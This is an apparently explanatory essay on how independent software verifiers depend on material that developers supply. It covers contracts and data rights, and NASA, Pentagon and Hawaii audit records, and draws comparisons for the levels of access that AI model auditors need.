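# Independent verifiers' dependence on what developers supply, and the case for internal access in AI audits

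## What an independent verifier does and what it needs from the developer

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of software by people who did not build it. Governments pay for it when a software error could kill someone, lose a spacecraft or stop benefits from reaching claimants. The verifier works mostly from requirements, designs, source code and test records made by the company under review (the developer). Outside auditors of AI models are in a similar position. Many want to see inside the models rather than only send questions and read the answers, and the record of government IV&V is a natural place to look for evidence on whether that helps.

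Contractors such as IBM developed the Space Shuttle's flight software, and NASA hired two other firms, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to check it. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes their work as "product oriented", which means analysing the developer's requirements, design, code and test plans and running separate tests. Most of what Intermetrics had to study therefore came from the companies it was checking. Nothing in the report's chapter on independent verification and validation suggests that any of them held material back. If one had, Intermetrics would have had no other source for material that existed only in the developer's files, such as a design document.

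NASA wanted outsiders because developers have a conflict of interest when they vouch for their own work. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the agency set up its IV&V programme after the commission on the 1986 Challenger accident reported. Two years later, reviewers learned that the company that developed the Shuttle software had also verified it, and they recommended moving verification outside the Shuttle programme. By 1993 NASA had only partly followed this recommendation, because the outside firms still reported to the agency at the same level as the developers.

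### Verification, validation and three kinds of independence

Verification checks that software matches its written specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Suppose the specification for a benefits system requires a payment to stop after 30 days without a reply from the claimant, but the law allows 60 days to reply. A program that stops the payment on day 30 passes verification but fails validation. Engineers now rarely do the two separately, but a verifier who had only the program could not do either.

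The main engineering standard for this work is IEEE 1012. Its 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independence by three parameters. Technical independence means that the verifier's staff took no part in development, form their own view of the problem and use their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the verification, chooses which parts of the software to examine, and reports its findings without asking the developer's permission. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget, though the budget can still be small. For fiscal year 2014, the NASA Office of Inspector General counted 17 projects that NASA had identified for IV&V and 13 that it could fund. A newer edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025) is now in force. NASA's *SWE-141*, which sets out which projects must have IV&V, uses the same three kinds of independence.

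All of this concerns who the verifier's people are, who directs them and who pays, not what the developer hands over. A verifier with full managerial independence can choose to examine the guidance module and still have no copy of it. The verifier's contract is usually with the customer, and there may be another company between the customer and the developer. In NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the "acquirer" who specifies the requirements and accepts the software is usually NASA, but it can also be a prime contractor buying from a subcontractor. NASA makes the software project responsible for providing the information that IV&V needs. Whether the project can do so depends partly on its data rights, the legal permission to use and share what a contractor made. Where a custom system contains proprietary software, NASA tells projects to negotiate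 access in the contract.

Independence can even worsen the shortage of information, because an outside verifier loses informal conversations with the developer's staff and has to rely on documents. IEEE describes five arrangements, from "classical" IV&V, in which a separate organisation has all three kinds of independence, to an "embedded" team inside the developer. It lists access to people who know the system as the benefit of using the developer's own staff. Air Force officials told the National Research Council that the further an IV&V team is from daily development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers.

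### One component, from requirements to operation

For each stage of a review, IEEE lists the inputs the verifier needs and the checks those inputs allow. An annex for reused software, which often arrives without its documentation, lists substitutes for missing inputs. IEEE also points to this annex for maintenance work on systems whose documents are missing.

The review starts with a statement of what the whole system is for and a specification of the software requirements. With both, the verifier can trace each software requirement to a system need and each system need to a software requirement, and can check whether each requirement is testable. For example, "shut down at low pressure" is not testable unless it specifies a pressure in kilopascals and a time limit. Without the specification, the verifier has to reconstruct the requirements from the user's manual. This is a weak substitute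 because, if the manual describes what the program does, the verifier can mistake an error in the program for a requirement.

The verifier next needs the design description, including the interfaces, to confirm that the design covers every requirement, that every part of the design traces back to a requirement, and that the pressure sensor and the routine use the same data format. If the developer cannot produce it, the verifier can interview the programmers and read the notes of old design reviews. IEEE calls this "not a totally independent analysis", and it can be no more reliable than the programmers' records and memories.

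Source code allows the closest check. The verifier reads the comparison between the measured pressure and the limit, follows what happens if the sensor returns no value, and looks for code that traces to no part of the design. Without source code, the verifier can use reverse compilation, which turns the program file back into rough pseudo-code. This is slow and the result is hard to read, but it reflects the actual program. Another substitute is black-box testing, in which the verifier feeds the program inputs and checks whether the outputs are right. IEEE puts black-box testing in its most desirable group of substitutes, ahead of reverse engineering, but warns that it misses errors that do not show in the outputs. For example, it would miss a wrong response to a sensor fault that nobody thought to simulate.

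For testing, the verifier needs the runnable program, the test plans and procedures, and the results. How much of the testing it does itself depends on the software's integrity level. IEEE defines four levels, based on the consequence of an error and the likelihood of the conditions that would trigger it. If an error could kill people, the software is at level 3 or 4, however rare those conditions are, and the verifier runs its own component tests. At level 2 it judges the developer's component test results, and at level 1 there is no component testing to judge. The scheme therefore includes some reliance on the developer for software whose failure would do less harm. If the developer's results are missing, the verifier has to run the tests itself. If it has no document giving the right answers, it can write a small model of the routine and compare the two. That takes time and money, and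 the model may contain the same mistake as the original.

Once the program is installed, the verifier needs the installation package and configuration records to establish a build match, meaning that the source code it examined produces exactly the program now running. Without them it can still test the installed copy from outside, but it can't be sure that its findings from the source code apply to that copy. During operation it needs problem reports, operating procedures and a record of every change. NASA includes configuration settings and all modifications in the as-built records that maintenance depends on, alongside the design, code and test results. Where such records do not exist, the verifier has to rely on interviews with operators and the software's history elsewhere. As a last resort, IEEE accepts circumstantial evidence, including engineering judgment, so long as the project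 recognises the risk and plans for it.

### Five ways supply can fail

The material a verifier needs from the developer can be late, partial, withheld, the wrong version, or lacking a correct explanation. Each problem affects the verifier differently, so "missing" is usually too imprecise a description.

Even good material can be less useful when it arrives *late*, because verification is meant to run alongside development. NASA warns that changes cost more once the project has settled the artifact that contains the defect. A verifier who gets the design after coding is finished can still find the error, but by then the project team has a schedule to protect and is less willing to hear about it.

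A *partial* delivery is harder to notice than a refusal. When a developer has *withheld* something, the verifier knows what it asked for and who refused, so it can name the gap in its report and look for a substitute. A verifier given an incomplete set of requirements cannot always tell that a fifth of them are missing. A 2003 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General found a similar problem with a list of projects. NASA, the customer rather than a contractor, had not given its own IV&V Facility a complete list of the agency's software projects, so the Facility could not identify all the projects that needed an assessment.

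A build match is meant to catch cases where the verifier read the *wrong version* of the code. Everything in its report may be true of that version but false of the one in service.

Finally, complete and current files can still mislead the verifier if they come *without a correct explanation*. For example, the developer may not say which of two modules is live, or may name the wrong one. Technical independence means the verifier should form its own understanding of the system, but with a large system it will often have to start from the developer's account. Where it cannot check that account, it is relying on a developer statement.

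### What an auditor can see of an AI model

AI auditors classify their access to a model by level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries to a model through an external interface and see the outputs, but not the computation in between. Most outside evaluations work this way. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, including logits (the raw scores a language model gives each possible next word before turning them into probabilities) and the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer).

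White-box access gives an auditor a full view of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the values it computes from those numbers for a particular input) and the architecture that connects them. The auditor can also alter the model and see what changes.

Outside-the-box access covers material about how developers built the system and how people use it, such as training data, documentation, logs and internal test results. It is separate from the level of access to the model, so an auditor may have much of this material but only black-box access, or may have the weights and no documents. The categories overlap somewhat, since Brundage and colleagues count a sample of internal logs as grey-box access.

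*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for deeper access, and several of its co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so it is not a neutral survey. Its four "assurance levels" are still useful to compare with the integrity levels in IEEE 1012, which rank software by the harm an error could do. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust from the company, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level.

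### Where the comparison with ordinary software holds

Most of the artifacts in the engine example have some counterpart in AI.

| Ordinary software | AI model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Written policy on how the model should behave | Both are text, but a behaviour policy rarely gives a figure to test against |
| Design documents | Architecture and training plan | Partial: they describe how developers made the model, not how it reaches an answer |
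| Source code | Training code; weights | No exact counterpart |
| Installed program | Deployed model with its standing instructions, filters and tools | Close |
| Test plans and results | Internal evaluations | Close |
| Version and change records | Saved copies from training; deployment settings | Close, though AI products change constantly |
| Problem reports | Incident reports and usage logs | Close |

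Source code is the exception, and it matters most for the argument over internal access. A programmer who reads the shutdown routine can find the line that compares the pressure with a limit and see that the limit is wrong. But when a language model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal comes from arithmetic on an enormous number of weights, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. An auditor can review the training code, which is ordinary source code, but it shows how the developers produced the weights, not what the finished model will do.

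Reverse compilation is probably the closest match among the IEEE substitutes, though an imperfect one. A compiled program is also a file of numbers, but it began as instructions that a person wrote, so there are instructions to recover. Nobody wrote instructions for the model's individual answers. Researchers do find structure in weights and activations, but they find it by experiment, and the result is closer to a finding about a natural object than to a line of code.

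The tracing that runs through the whole IEEE 1012 procedure does not work for model weights. An auditor cannot match a sentence in a behaviour policy to the weights that carry it out, or search for weights that serve no stated purpose. White-box access mostly lets an auditor run experiments on a model, rather than read it as a verifier reads source code. Those experiments may be very useful, but we cannot justify white-box access simply by reusing the argument for reading source code.

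The supply failures carry over more easily from flight software to AI. Brundage and colleagues call partial delivery the "completeness problem". At high levels of assurance, an auditor has to confirm that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process. Receiving the wrong version is, if anything, a bigger hazard than in flight software, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even an auditor who has the right weights may be examining the wrong system if the product in service adds filters and instructions that the developer did not supply.

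## Contracts and data rights: what a verifier is entitled to see

A verifier of US government software gets most of its material through the government's contract with the developer, which has to settle both delivery and data rights. Delivery terms specify which artifacts the company must hand over, in what form and by what date. Data rights determine what the government may do with its copies, including whether it may show them to anyone else.

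A contract can secure rights to source code without securing its delivery, or the reverse. Suppose the Army pays for all of a program's development, and so may use the code for any purpose, but the contract lists only the installed program as a deliverable. The source code stays on the company's servers, where the verifier cannot read it. Or suppose the source code arrives on time, but is marked with a legend that bars its release outside the government. Civil servants can open it, but a hired verifier may have no right to. Most of NASA's verifiers are contractors. In May 2014, the NASA Office of Inspector General counted 224 contractors among the 273 people doing IV&V work for the agency.

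### Who paid, and who may read

Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have worked from new data-rights rules in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. (The Department of War is the current name of the Defense Department, and a class deviation is an instruction to use new wording in place of the published regulation.) According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), formal rulemaking with public comment will follow, so the wording may still change. The older clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), covered software and its documentation. Its replacement also covers technical data, such as engineering drawings. The government's rights still depend mainly on who paid for the development.

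| Category | Who paid for development | What an outside verifier may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government | Read and use the material freely |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company | Read and use it for government work, under non-disclosure terms |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The company | Read it as a qualifying support contractor, or with the company's permission |
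| Restricted rights (software) | The company | Much the same, but normally run the program on only one computer at a time |
| Specifically negotiated licence | Either or both | Whatever the two sides agreed |
| Commercial software licence | Usually the company | Whatever the seller's licence allows |

Source code, algorithms and design details count as software under these rules. A company that wrote a program with its own money can therefore restrict the design description as well as the code. Test records are easier to share, because the government gets unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the testing as part of the work. It also gets unlimited rights in any software documentation the contract requires, but "documentation" here means user's manuals and installation instructions, not specifications.

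Government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights after five years. Small-business research contracts are an exception to the rule that rights depend on who paid. The government funds the work but normally gets only limited or restricted rights for the first 20 years. Officials also determine who paid for each piece separately, down to a single subroutine where practicable. One program can therefore contain some routines that any verifier may read and others that are restricted, and a restricted routine may be the one that matters for safety.

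The government may show material in the categories that companies paid for to a "covered Government support contractor", a firm whose main task is to give the government independent advice or technical help in overseeing a programme. An IV&V firm seems to fit this definition, provided it has no affiliation with the prime contractor, a first-tier subcontractor or any direct competitor of theirs, and its contract includes a clause limiting what it does with other companies' marked material. A firm that a prime contractor hires to check a subcontractor would not fit, because it does not work directly for the government.

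Recipients whose contracts lack that clause sign a standard use and non-disclosure agreement. The agreement lets the owner of the material sue them directly and requires them to destroy their copies within 30 days of an agreed date. For restricted software, it also forbids decompiling and reverse engineering. A firm that signs to get the installed program therefore gives up reverse compilation, one of the IEEE substitutes for missing source code.

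Even so, an independent firm working for the Pentagon can probably read most of the non-commercial material the Pentagon holds. The more common obstacle is probably that nobody ordered the source code.

The two sides can also write their own licence. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes one for the F/A-18 fighter. The programme can share some of the technical data freely. The government may share other data only after giving the manufacturer the first chance to do certain work. The last group is 20 system specifications, which a small number of programme officials may view on request. A hired verifier presumably could not see these, at least until the manufacturer finishes removing sensitive information.

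Commercial software is harder for a verifier to examine than the cases above. The government buys it under the licence that the seller offers the public. Contracting officers may not demand technical information that the seller does not customarily provide, except about changes the government paid for. Most sellers of proprietary software do not give customers the source code, so an agency that wants it has to negotiate, and the seller can refuse. An AI model already on sale to the public would normally come under these terms. An agency with a valid licence and full use of the model could still need the developer's consent before an auditor could examine the weights.

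### Civilian agencies and NASA

Civilian agencies use the Federal Acquisition Regulation's data clauses. In the version before the current rewrite, the government normally got unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, and there was no standard category of government purpose rights. But a company could withhold privately developed software and supply a description of its function and performance instead, unless the contract specifically called for the software. This made the civilian default worse for a verifier in one respect, because the government might never receive privately funded code.

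NASA deals with this by making its own project managers responsible for access. Under its software engineering requirements, a manager must make sure that IV&V has the development artifacts, source code and data it needs, and must require developers to give NASA electronic access to source code written for the project. Under the companion assurance standard, NASA's assurance staff confirm that IV&V has this access. These rules bind a company only through its contract, so a manager who left source code out of the contract must still provide it to IV&V but cannot demand it from the company.

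The problem is worse when NASA buys a service, such as the delivery of cargo to orbit, and the company keeps the vehicle and its software. IV&V can then examine the flight software only to the extent the contract allows. NASA's advice to negotiate access in the contract still applies, but a company that developed the vehicle with its own money and sells flights to other customers has less reason to agree.

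### Buying the material later

A *deferred ordering* clause lets the government ask for material that it did not list at the start. Contracting officers include one when they foresee a possible need but have no firm requirement. The government can then order any data or software generated under the contract, up to three years after it has accepted everything else or the contract has ended, whichever is later. "Generated" means first created in performing that contract, so the clause does not cover code that the company brought to it. Ordering a file does not give the government any wider rights in it.

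A *priced option* fixes in advance what the government will pay if it decides to buy a particular artifact by a particular date. It can cover code that the company already had. The Pentagon's rules tell contracting officers to have bidders price each item of data or software separately where practicable. GAO also points to a federal statute that directs the Pentagon, as far as practicable, to negotiate a price for technical data before it chooses a contractor to develop, produce or sustain a major weapon system. Before that choice, several bidders are competing, and one that asks a high price for source code can lose the contract. Afterwards, the government has only one seller to negotiate with. However, bidders may charge for granting an option, nobody may ever need the material, and the option is worthless if an official lets the date pass.

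If technical data is late or defective, the government can also withhold up to 10 percent of the contract price until the data meets the contract's requirements. It can do so only for data that the contract requires.

### A contract without source code

Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to build an engine controller. The contract requires the installed program, a user's manual and test reports, but no source code. The company wrote the low-pressure shutdown routine years earlier with its own money and never sold it as a product. The Pentagon pays for everything else. In the second year, the Pentagon hires an independent verification and validation (IV&V) firm, which asks for the source code. The acquisition rules set some of the time limits in this example, and the other durations are guesses.

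The contracting officer first has to work out what the Pentagon already has a right to. This doesn't weaken the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it can be a large job on an old programme. GAO reports that the Global Hawk drone programme used an Air Force software tool to search thousands of contract documents for this purpose, and that the programme estimated that the tool saved $1.75 million in labour.

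If the contract has a deferred ordering clause, the officer can then order the code that the Pentagon paid for. The company has to comply, so the Pentagon again gives up little bargaining power. But packaging the code and checking what arrives might take two or three months. By then the company will have written much of the program, so a design error will cost more to fix. If the clause is missing, the officer needs the company to agree to change the contract.

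The clause does not cover the shutdown routine, because the company did not create it under this contract. No other supplier has the routine, so the company can demand a high price, offer to let the verifier read the code on its premises, or refuse. The Pentagon could have chosen another bidder before awarding the contract, but changing supplier in year two would mean starting again, and the company knows this. The negotiation might take six months. On these guesses, the verifier first reads the code that shuts down the engine seven months after asking for it, and the Pentagon has paid whatever a sole supplier could get.

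The officer might also suspect that public money went into the routine after all, and challenge the restriction. To do that, the officer needs reasonable grounds to doubt the company's claim; wanting wider rights is not enough. The company has 60 days to respond, and the officer normally has another 60 to decide. The Pentagon must generally respect the restriction until any appeal is over. The challenge could therefore take up to four months before an appeal, and it would put the Pentagon in a dispute with the only people who can explain the code. If the Pentagon won, it would have wider rights in the routine, but the company would still have no obligation to deliver it.

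The IV&V firm's corporate ties can cause further delay. If a sister company competes with the developer in engine controllers, the firm does not qualify as a covered support contractor, and the Pentagon has to find another verifier or ask the developer's permission.

Agreeing an option on the source code before awarding the contract would have avoided most of this. The Pentagon would have had to pay for the option, and that money would perhaps have been wasted if it had never hired a verifier.

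### Programmes that failed to secure their rights

GAO examined five weapon programmes in 2025: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five depended on single suppliers for some maintenance because they lacked technical data or the rights to use it. F/A-18 maintainers had tried for over a decade to buy the rights for certain radio-frequency cables. Without those rights, they took cables from grounded aircraft. F-35 officials said the data they received was often out of date and that they had to pay for access to the contractor's systems to see the current version.

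GAO selected these programmes partly because they had known data rights problems, so they do not show how common the problem is. A Pentagon survey that GAO cites is better evidence. It went to more than 200 programmes, and half of those that responded had shortages of data or rights that hindered competitive buying or the military's own maintenance. Most could not overcome the barriers they met. Nearly half said the price they were quoted for data or rights was not fair and reasonable. These are the buyers' own accounts, and sellers might judge the prices differently.

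In the Stryker programme, the Army did much better at getting data rights when it asked while companies were still competing, though the comparison is rough. It repeatedly tried and failed to get unlimited data rights for the base vehicle. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year technical support contract, without competition, worth about $534 million. That money bought support services, so the figure doesn't measure what the missing rights would have cost. In an earlier competition to fit a new weapon system to the vehicle, the Army scored bidders more highly if they offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete technical data package.

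Contractual rights are not always enough, because officials also need to know what those rights are. F/A-18 officials told GAO that they rejected 80 percent of data deliveries because the contractor had marked them improperly. An incorrect marking could prevent a verifier from seeing a file that the government is free to share. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that the Air Force lacked reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended in the programmes reviewed.

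Nearly all this evidence is about repairs, and GAO did not ask whether verifiers lacked source code. The bargaining problem is the same, though, because repair depots and verifiers both need something that only the developer has. Verifiers have fewer alternatives, since a depot can take a cable from another aircraft.

### Congress and the contractors

Congress came close to changing the rules in 2025, when senators proposed a military "right to repair", a right to the data troops need to fix their own equipment. The final defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 left out the significant repair provisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The compromise requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its weapon-system technical data (Holland & Knight, 2025). A spokesperson for the House Armed Services Committee told Fox News that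 the Pentagon must also audit its contracts for missing data rights and decide whether the cause is a defective law or a defective contract, which is the cause in the engine example.

The defense bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee adopted a bipartisan amendment that would make government purpose rights the default (Breaking Defense, *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*, 2026). A company would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to tighter restrictions, according to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*. The Senate Armed Services Committee also moved the burden of proof to contractors. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026)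 was still comparing the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version, so the change was not yet law.

Either bill would give a verifier only limited help. The Senate text that Defense Daily quotes applies to data and software "delivered under a contract". It would widen the government's rights in what a company hands over, but it would not make the company hand over source code that the contract left out. A separate Senate proposal, section 5811, would let the government ask a court to order a contractor to deliver disputed data before the contractor had appealed. But it seems to apply only if a contract arguably already requires the contractor to deliver that data.

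Contractors oppose all of these changes. In a letter to Congress, published in September by the Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO, 2026), 15 trade associations argue that default rights would let the Pentagon share privately funded technology with third parties, for competitive procurement or even to develop new products. A company that feared this might refuse to bid, or offer an older version of its product. The risk is greatest for a start-up whose value rests on one technology. The associations also expect that taxpayers would pay for rights the Pentagon will never use, and they say commercial firms often lack the accounting records needed to prove who funded what. They want Congress to wait and see how well last year's act works.

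Supporters have answered some of these objections. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the 2025 proposal, told Roll Call that hundreds of small businesses backed it (*Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language*, 2025). Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reports that some intellectual property scholars think the 2027 provisions would protect patents and trade secrets. Most respondents to the survey of 200 programmes had tried and failed to remove the barriers, which counts against the associations' argument that the Pentagon can already negotiate for any extra rights it needs. But GAO partly supports the contractors, having found that asking for more data than a programme needs can raise costs or lead companies not to bid.

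The fear of leaks to competitors is a stronger objection to government purpose rights than to verification, because a verifier needs to read and test the code but doesn't need to manufacture anything from it or pass it to a rival bidder. Existing rules exclude support contractors with ties to direct competitors, and the standard non-disclosure agreement lets the owner sue. AI companies' own secrecy claims may need different safeguards. The objection about price is harder to answer, because a company that has to open its source code to outsiders will probably charge for it. An agency can find out how much by asking every bidder for a price before choosing a winner.

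## What audits of government programmes report about late and missing material

Auditors of American government programmes have recorded several cases in which a verifier or tester received a developer's material late or not at all. Most of these auditors were examining budgets, schedules or management, and noted the supply problems incidentally. The fullest account comes from Hawaii, where a firm hired by the state described month by month what a software company would let it see.

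### NASA projects without a verifier

Some NASA projects had no independent verification and validation (IV&V), so there was no verifier to give access to. Two spacecraft lost at Mars in 1999 had gone without IV&V because money was tight, according to an inspector general's report covered in Aviation Week's *NASA Lacks IV&V*.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) examined whether NASA's procedures gave each software project the right level of IV&V. It found that NASA had given its IV&V Facility only a partial list of projects. The Facility's staff contacted NASA centres and searched the agency's websites to compile their own list, but that was incomplete too. One likely candidate for IV&V was a $72 million laboratory for fluids and combustion experiments on the International Space Station. The project's managers did not assess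 whether the laboratory needed IV&V until the auditors raised it, and then concluded that it did.

NASA's IV&V policy applied to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for the agency, only if the contract included it, and the contract in force at the time did not. NASA managers told the auditors that amending the contract would not be prudent or cost-effective, so they put the requirement into the next one, which took effect in October 2003.

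For its 2014 audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General reviewed the agency's software inventory and the IV&V programme's spending, and interviewed the officials who chose projects. Each year the Office of the Chief Engineer asked every NASA location what software it had in development, and picked the projects where failure was most likely and would do the most damage. A board then recommended which to fund. The auditors thought this selection was appropriate, but the programme did not have enough money for every project chosen. In fiscal year 2013 it spent about a third of its $37.5 million budget on facilities and running costs. In 2010 NASA had paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building it did not own. The auditors estimated that cheaper offices could free as much as $9.7 million over four years.

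Both audits were about which projects got a verifier. They are little help on how promptly developers supplied the verifiers that NASA did fund.

### A verifier shut out of testing in Hawaii

Hawaii is replacing the system that handles its unemployment insurance. The project has a budget of $46.8 million and began in March 2024, and the new system is scheduled to go live in March 2027. The Hawaii Revised Statutes (2021) require the state's chief information officer to send each IV&V report to the legislature within ten days of receiving it, so the verifier's complaints are public. They also require the department sponsoring a project to cooperate with the verifier, but whether the software company must also cooperate presumably depends on its contract.

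The first problems were with documents. In March 2025 Public Consulting Group (2025), the firm that does the IV&V, found that five project documents were overdue and could not locate two others that the project considered complete. In May and June the software company delivered 16 finished plans and operating documents. Under the project's rules the verifier should have reviewed each draft before final approval, but Public Consulting Group (2025) reported that the state had approved, accepted and paid for 14 of them without that review, in what the firm called extenuating circumstances. Once the state had paid, the company had no contractual duty to update the operating documents, even if the verifier found a mistake. In October the company supplied a schedule for reviewing its documents, and the verifier closed these findings.

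The dispute over testing was more serious, because the company had the material and withheld it. Daily testing meetings began in mid-September 2025. The verifier's staff were invited and then asked to stay away, on the grounds that the testing team wasn't ready for them. They asked when they could come back and got no answer. Public Consulting Group's *IV&V Monthly Status Report* (2025) for November also records that the company denied them the test plans and test results in the project's tracking tool. They also could not use the QA environment, a copy of the system set aside for testing. The company was not reporting figures on test quality or defects, and it had "expressed reluctance" to provide them. The verifier raised its risk rating for testing to high.

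The verifier still had some access. On a site visit in October, its staff watched testers at work and saw a demonstration of the software on the company's development system. They could also see that seven tests run by the state's own experts had been recorded as failed for more than two months without anyone logging a linked defect. These reports give only the verifier's side. The company was reorganising its testing at the time and may have had reasons for keeping outsiders away while it did so.

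Public Consulting Group's *IV&V Monthly Status Report* (2026) for December shows that the company had given way on the test plans by the end of the month, but not on the QA environment. The verifier still could not confirm the project's main measure of progress, the share of requirements built and released for testing.

| Month | Share built and released, as the project reported it | What the verifier could see of testing |
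|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 40% | No test plans, QA environment or test figures; excluded from meetings |
| November 2025 | 44% | The same |
| December 2025 | 49% | Full test plans; few figures, limited access to meetings and no QA environment |
| May 2026 | 73% | Results of the state experts' tests; could not confirm the share released |

The developer supplied every percentage in the table. The next month's report gives a different figure for November, 47 percent. That may be a routine correction, but a verifier with access to the QA environment could have checked the figure directly.

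According to Public Consulting Group's *IV&V Monthly Status Report* for May 2026, the project had released 166 of 1,150 requirements to the state's experts for testing. Of the 134 that had a result, 36 percent had failed. These may not be typical of the rest, but they show that a released requirement does not necessarily work. Testing was 7 percent complete, compared with the 42 percent scheduled. The verifier calculated that the experts would need more than four years to finish at the current rate.

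We can't conclude that the missing access caused any of this. State experts had paused their own testing for several months in 2025, so the verifier had less to see for part of that time. Testing was also still far behind schedule five months after the company opened its test plans. In the autumn, the verifier mainly lost the chance to warn the state earlier and with better evidence.

### Old schedules and a misleading forecast

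The same project had examples of the other failures, mostly in its management records. The company was supposed to deliver a new schedule in December 2025, with a formal request to change the old one. The request was late, and its expected date changed twice that month. In the meantime, the verifier had no current delivery date to report to the legislature.

In May 2026 there was no updated schedule, so the verifier worked from one dated 27 April. This is a mild case of the *wrong version*, as is a spreadsheet for tracking connections to other systems. The spreadsheet listed 25 requirements as in progress, but the project had updated only two of them in its official tracking tool that month, and some of the spreadsheet's links led to the wrong requirement. A verifier relying on either record could have described the project inaccurately. That risk is much smaller than the risk of examining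 code that differs from the code in service.

The state's project office, not the company, supplied the clearest example of material *without a correct explanation*. Its dashboard at one stage showed development finishing four months early. The forecast made no allowance for new user stories (short descriptions of things the system must do), although the list had grown by nearly 300 in three months. The verifier had the underlying counts, so it could make its own forecast, and in November 2025 it expected development to finish between two weeks and a month late. It would have had little reason to doubt the earlier date if it had received only the dashboard. At the end of December, the project office had still not corrected the dashboard's forecast.

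Two other Hawaiian projects had similar trouble. One was the state's new business registration system, which Public Consulting Group also verified. In January 2025 the firm could not confirm the project's total budget because it could count only the contracts it had received, and it disclosed that the delivery was partial (Public Consulting Group, 2025). The chief information officer's letter sending this report to the legislature is dated 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the period the report covers. Whatever the reason, a verifier's findings can be delayed after it finishes its work as well as before it starts.

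Civil Beat (2024) reported that an independent monitor of the state's highways finance system had found a large backlog of deliverables. Key consultants had left the year before, and knowledge transfer was inadequate. State staff told the monitor they had trouble following meetings because they did not know the software well enough. Clearing the backlog would not have solved this problem, because some of the people who could explain the system had left.

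### Waiting for software and laboratories

Most of the delays in Hawaii lasted months. In defence and space programmes, testers have also lost time because a contractor's software was late or the equipment they needed was in a contractor's laboratory.

In 2021 GAO audited Block 4, an upgrade to the F-35 fighter, and Nextgov's *Watchdog Says Software Development Issues May Force F-35 Delay* summarises the main findings. Lockheed Martin was supposed to send new software to the test aircraft every six months, in four increments. In one recent delivery it had completed only 64 percent of the planned work. Test pilots told GAO that the company had missed the first increment of another delivery, so they had lost crucial time to look for defects early. As a result, testing missed some defects. Between December 2017 and September 2020, the programme found more than 650 software defects after the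 software had been delivered to the test aircraft.

This is the most direct evidence in these audits that late supply causes testers to miss defects. But it rests on the pilots' own judgment and doesn't show how many defects testers missed. The total of 650 doesn't show this either, because it includes defects that testers would have found at that stage anyway. GAO also found that the Pentagon's programme office could not get software figures quickly or reliably enough to oversee the contractor. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations, including one to install automated tools for collecting the figures.

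The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, a government-run simulator in Maryland, affected a larger decision. Pilots use it to fly against air defences denser than a test range can reproduce. The F-35 programme office chose it in 2015 after giving up on a simulator that Lockheed Martin was developing. The government could model enemy radars and missiles itself, but it needed Lockheed Martin's software models of the aircraft and its sensors. Without them, the tests would have relied on an outsider's guess at how an F-35 behaves.

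Formal operational testing began in December 2018, but the simulator trials did not finish until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than first planned. By then Lockheed Martin had already delivered hundreds of aircraft, which would have shared any fault the trials revealed. The government ran the test facility but still depended on the company for its models. It also had to build and validate the rest of the simulator, so these dates don't show how much of the delay came from waiting for those models.

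The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Development of Ground and Flight Application Software for the Artemis Program* (2020) reviewed a single project through its documents, its finances and interviews with staff and contractors. The project team was writing the software that launch controllers use to prepare the Orion capsule and its rocket. To test it, the team needed an emulator, equipment that imitates the ground systems at the launch site. NASA had built the emulator itself but installed it in June 2017 in Lockheed Martin's laboratory in Colorado, alongside a mock-up of Orion. Arranging for the team to use it remotely from Florida then took two years. The engineers could receive data starting in September 2019 and send commands starting in November.

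The delay affected a NASA development team, not a verifier. NASA's IV&V programme evaluated the same software, and the audit does not report that the programme had any trouble getting what it needed. The case is relevant only because an outside verifier asking for a connection to a contractor's laboratory would face the same security questions.

Both sides contributed to the delay. Lockheed Martin was worried about information security, and NASA had its own security requirements. The two had to agree on a network design, and someone had to pay for extra firewalls. They eventually split the access into two parts and got the simpler one working first. In the meantime, the team could travel to Colorado, although laboratory time was hard to book. Remote access was technically possible, since a similar laboratory at a NASA centre in Alabama already offered it.

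By October 2019 the software had cost $51 million, about $14 million more than planned. The auditors mainly blamed changing requirements and late hardware from the Orion and rocket programmes, so the access dispute does not explain most of the overrun. They also recommended that NASA write down what it had learned about negotiating access to contractors' laboratories, and NASA agreed.

### A good score with access left out

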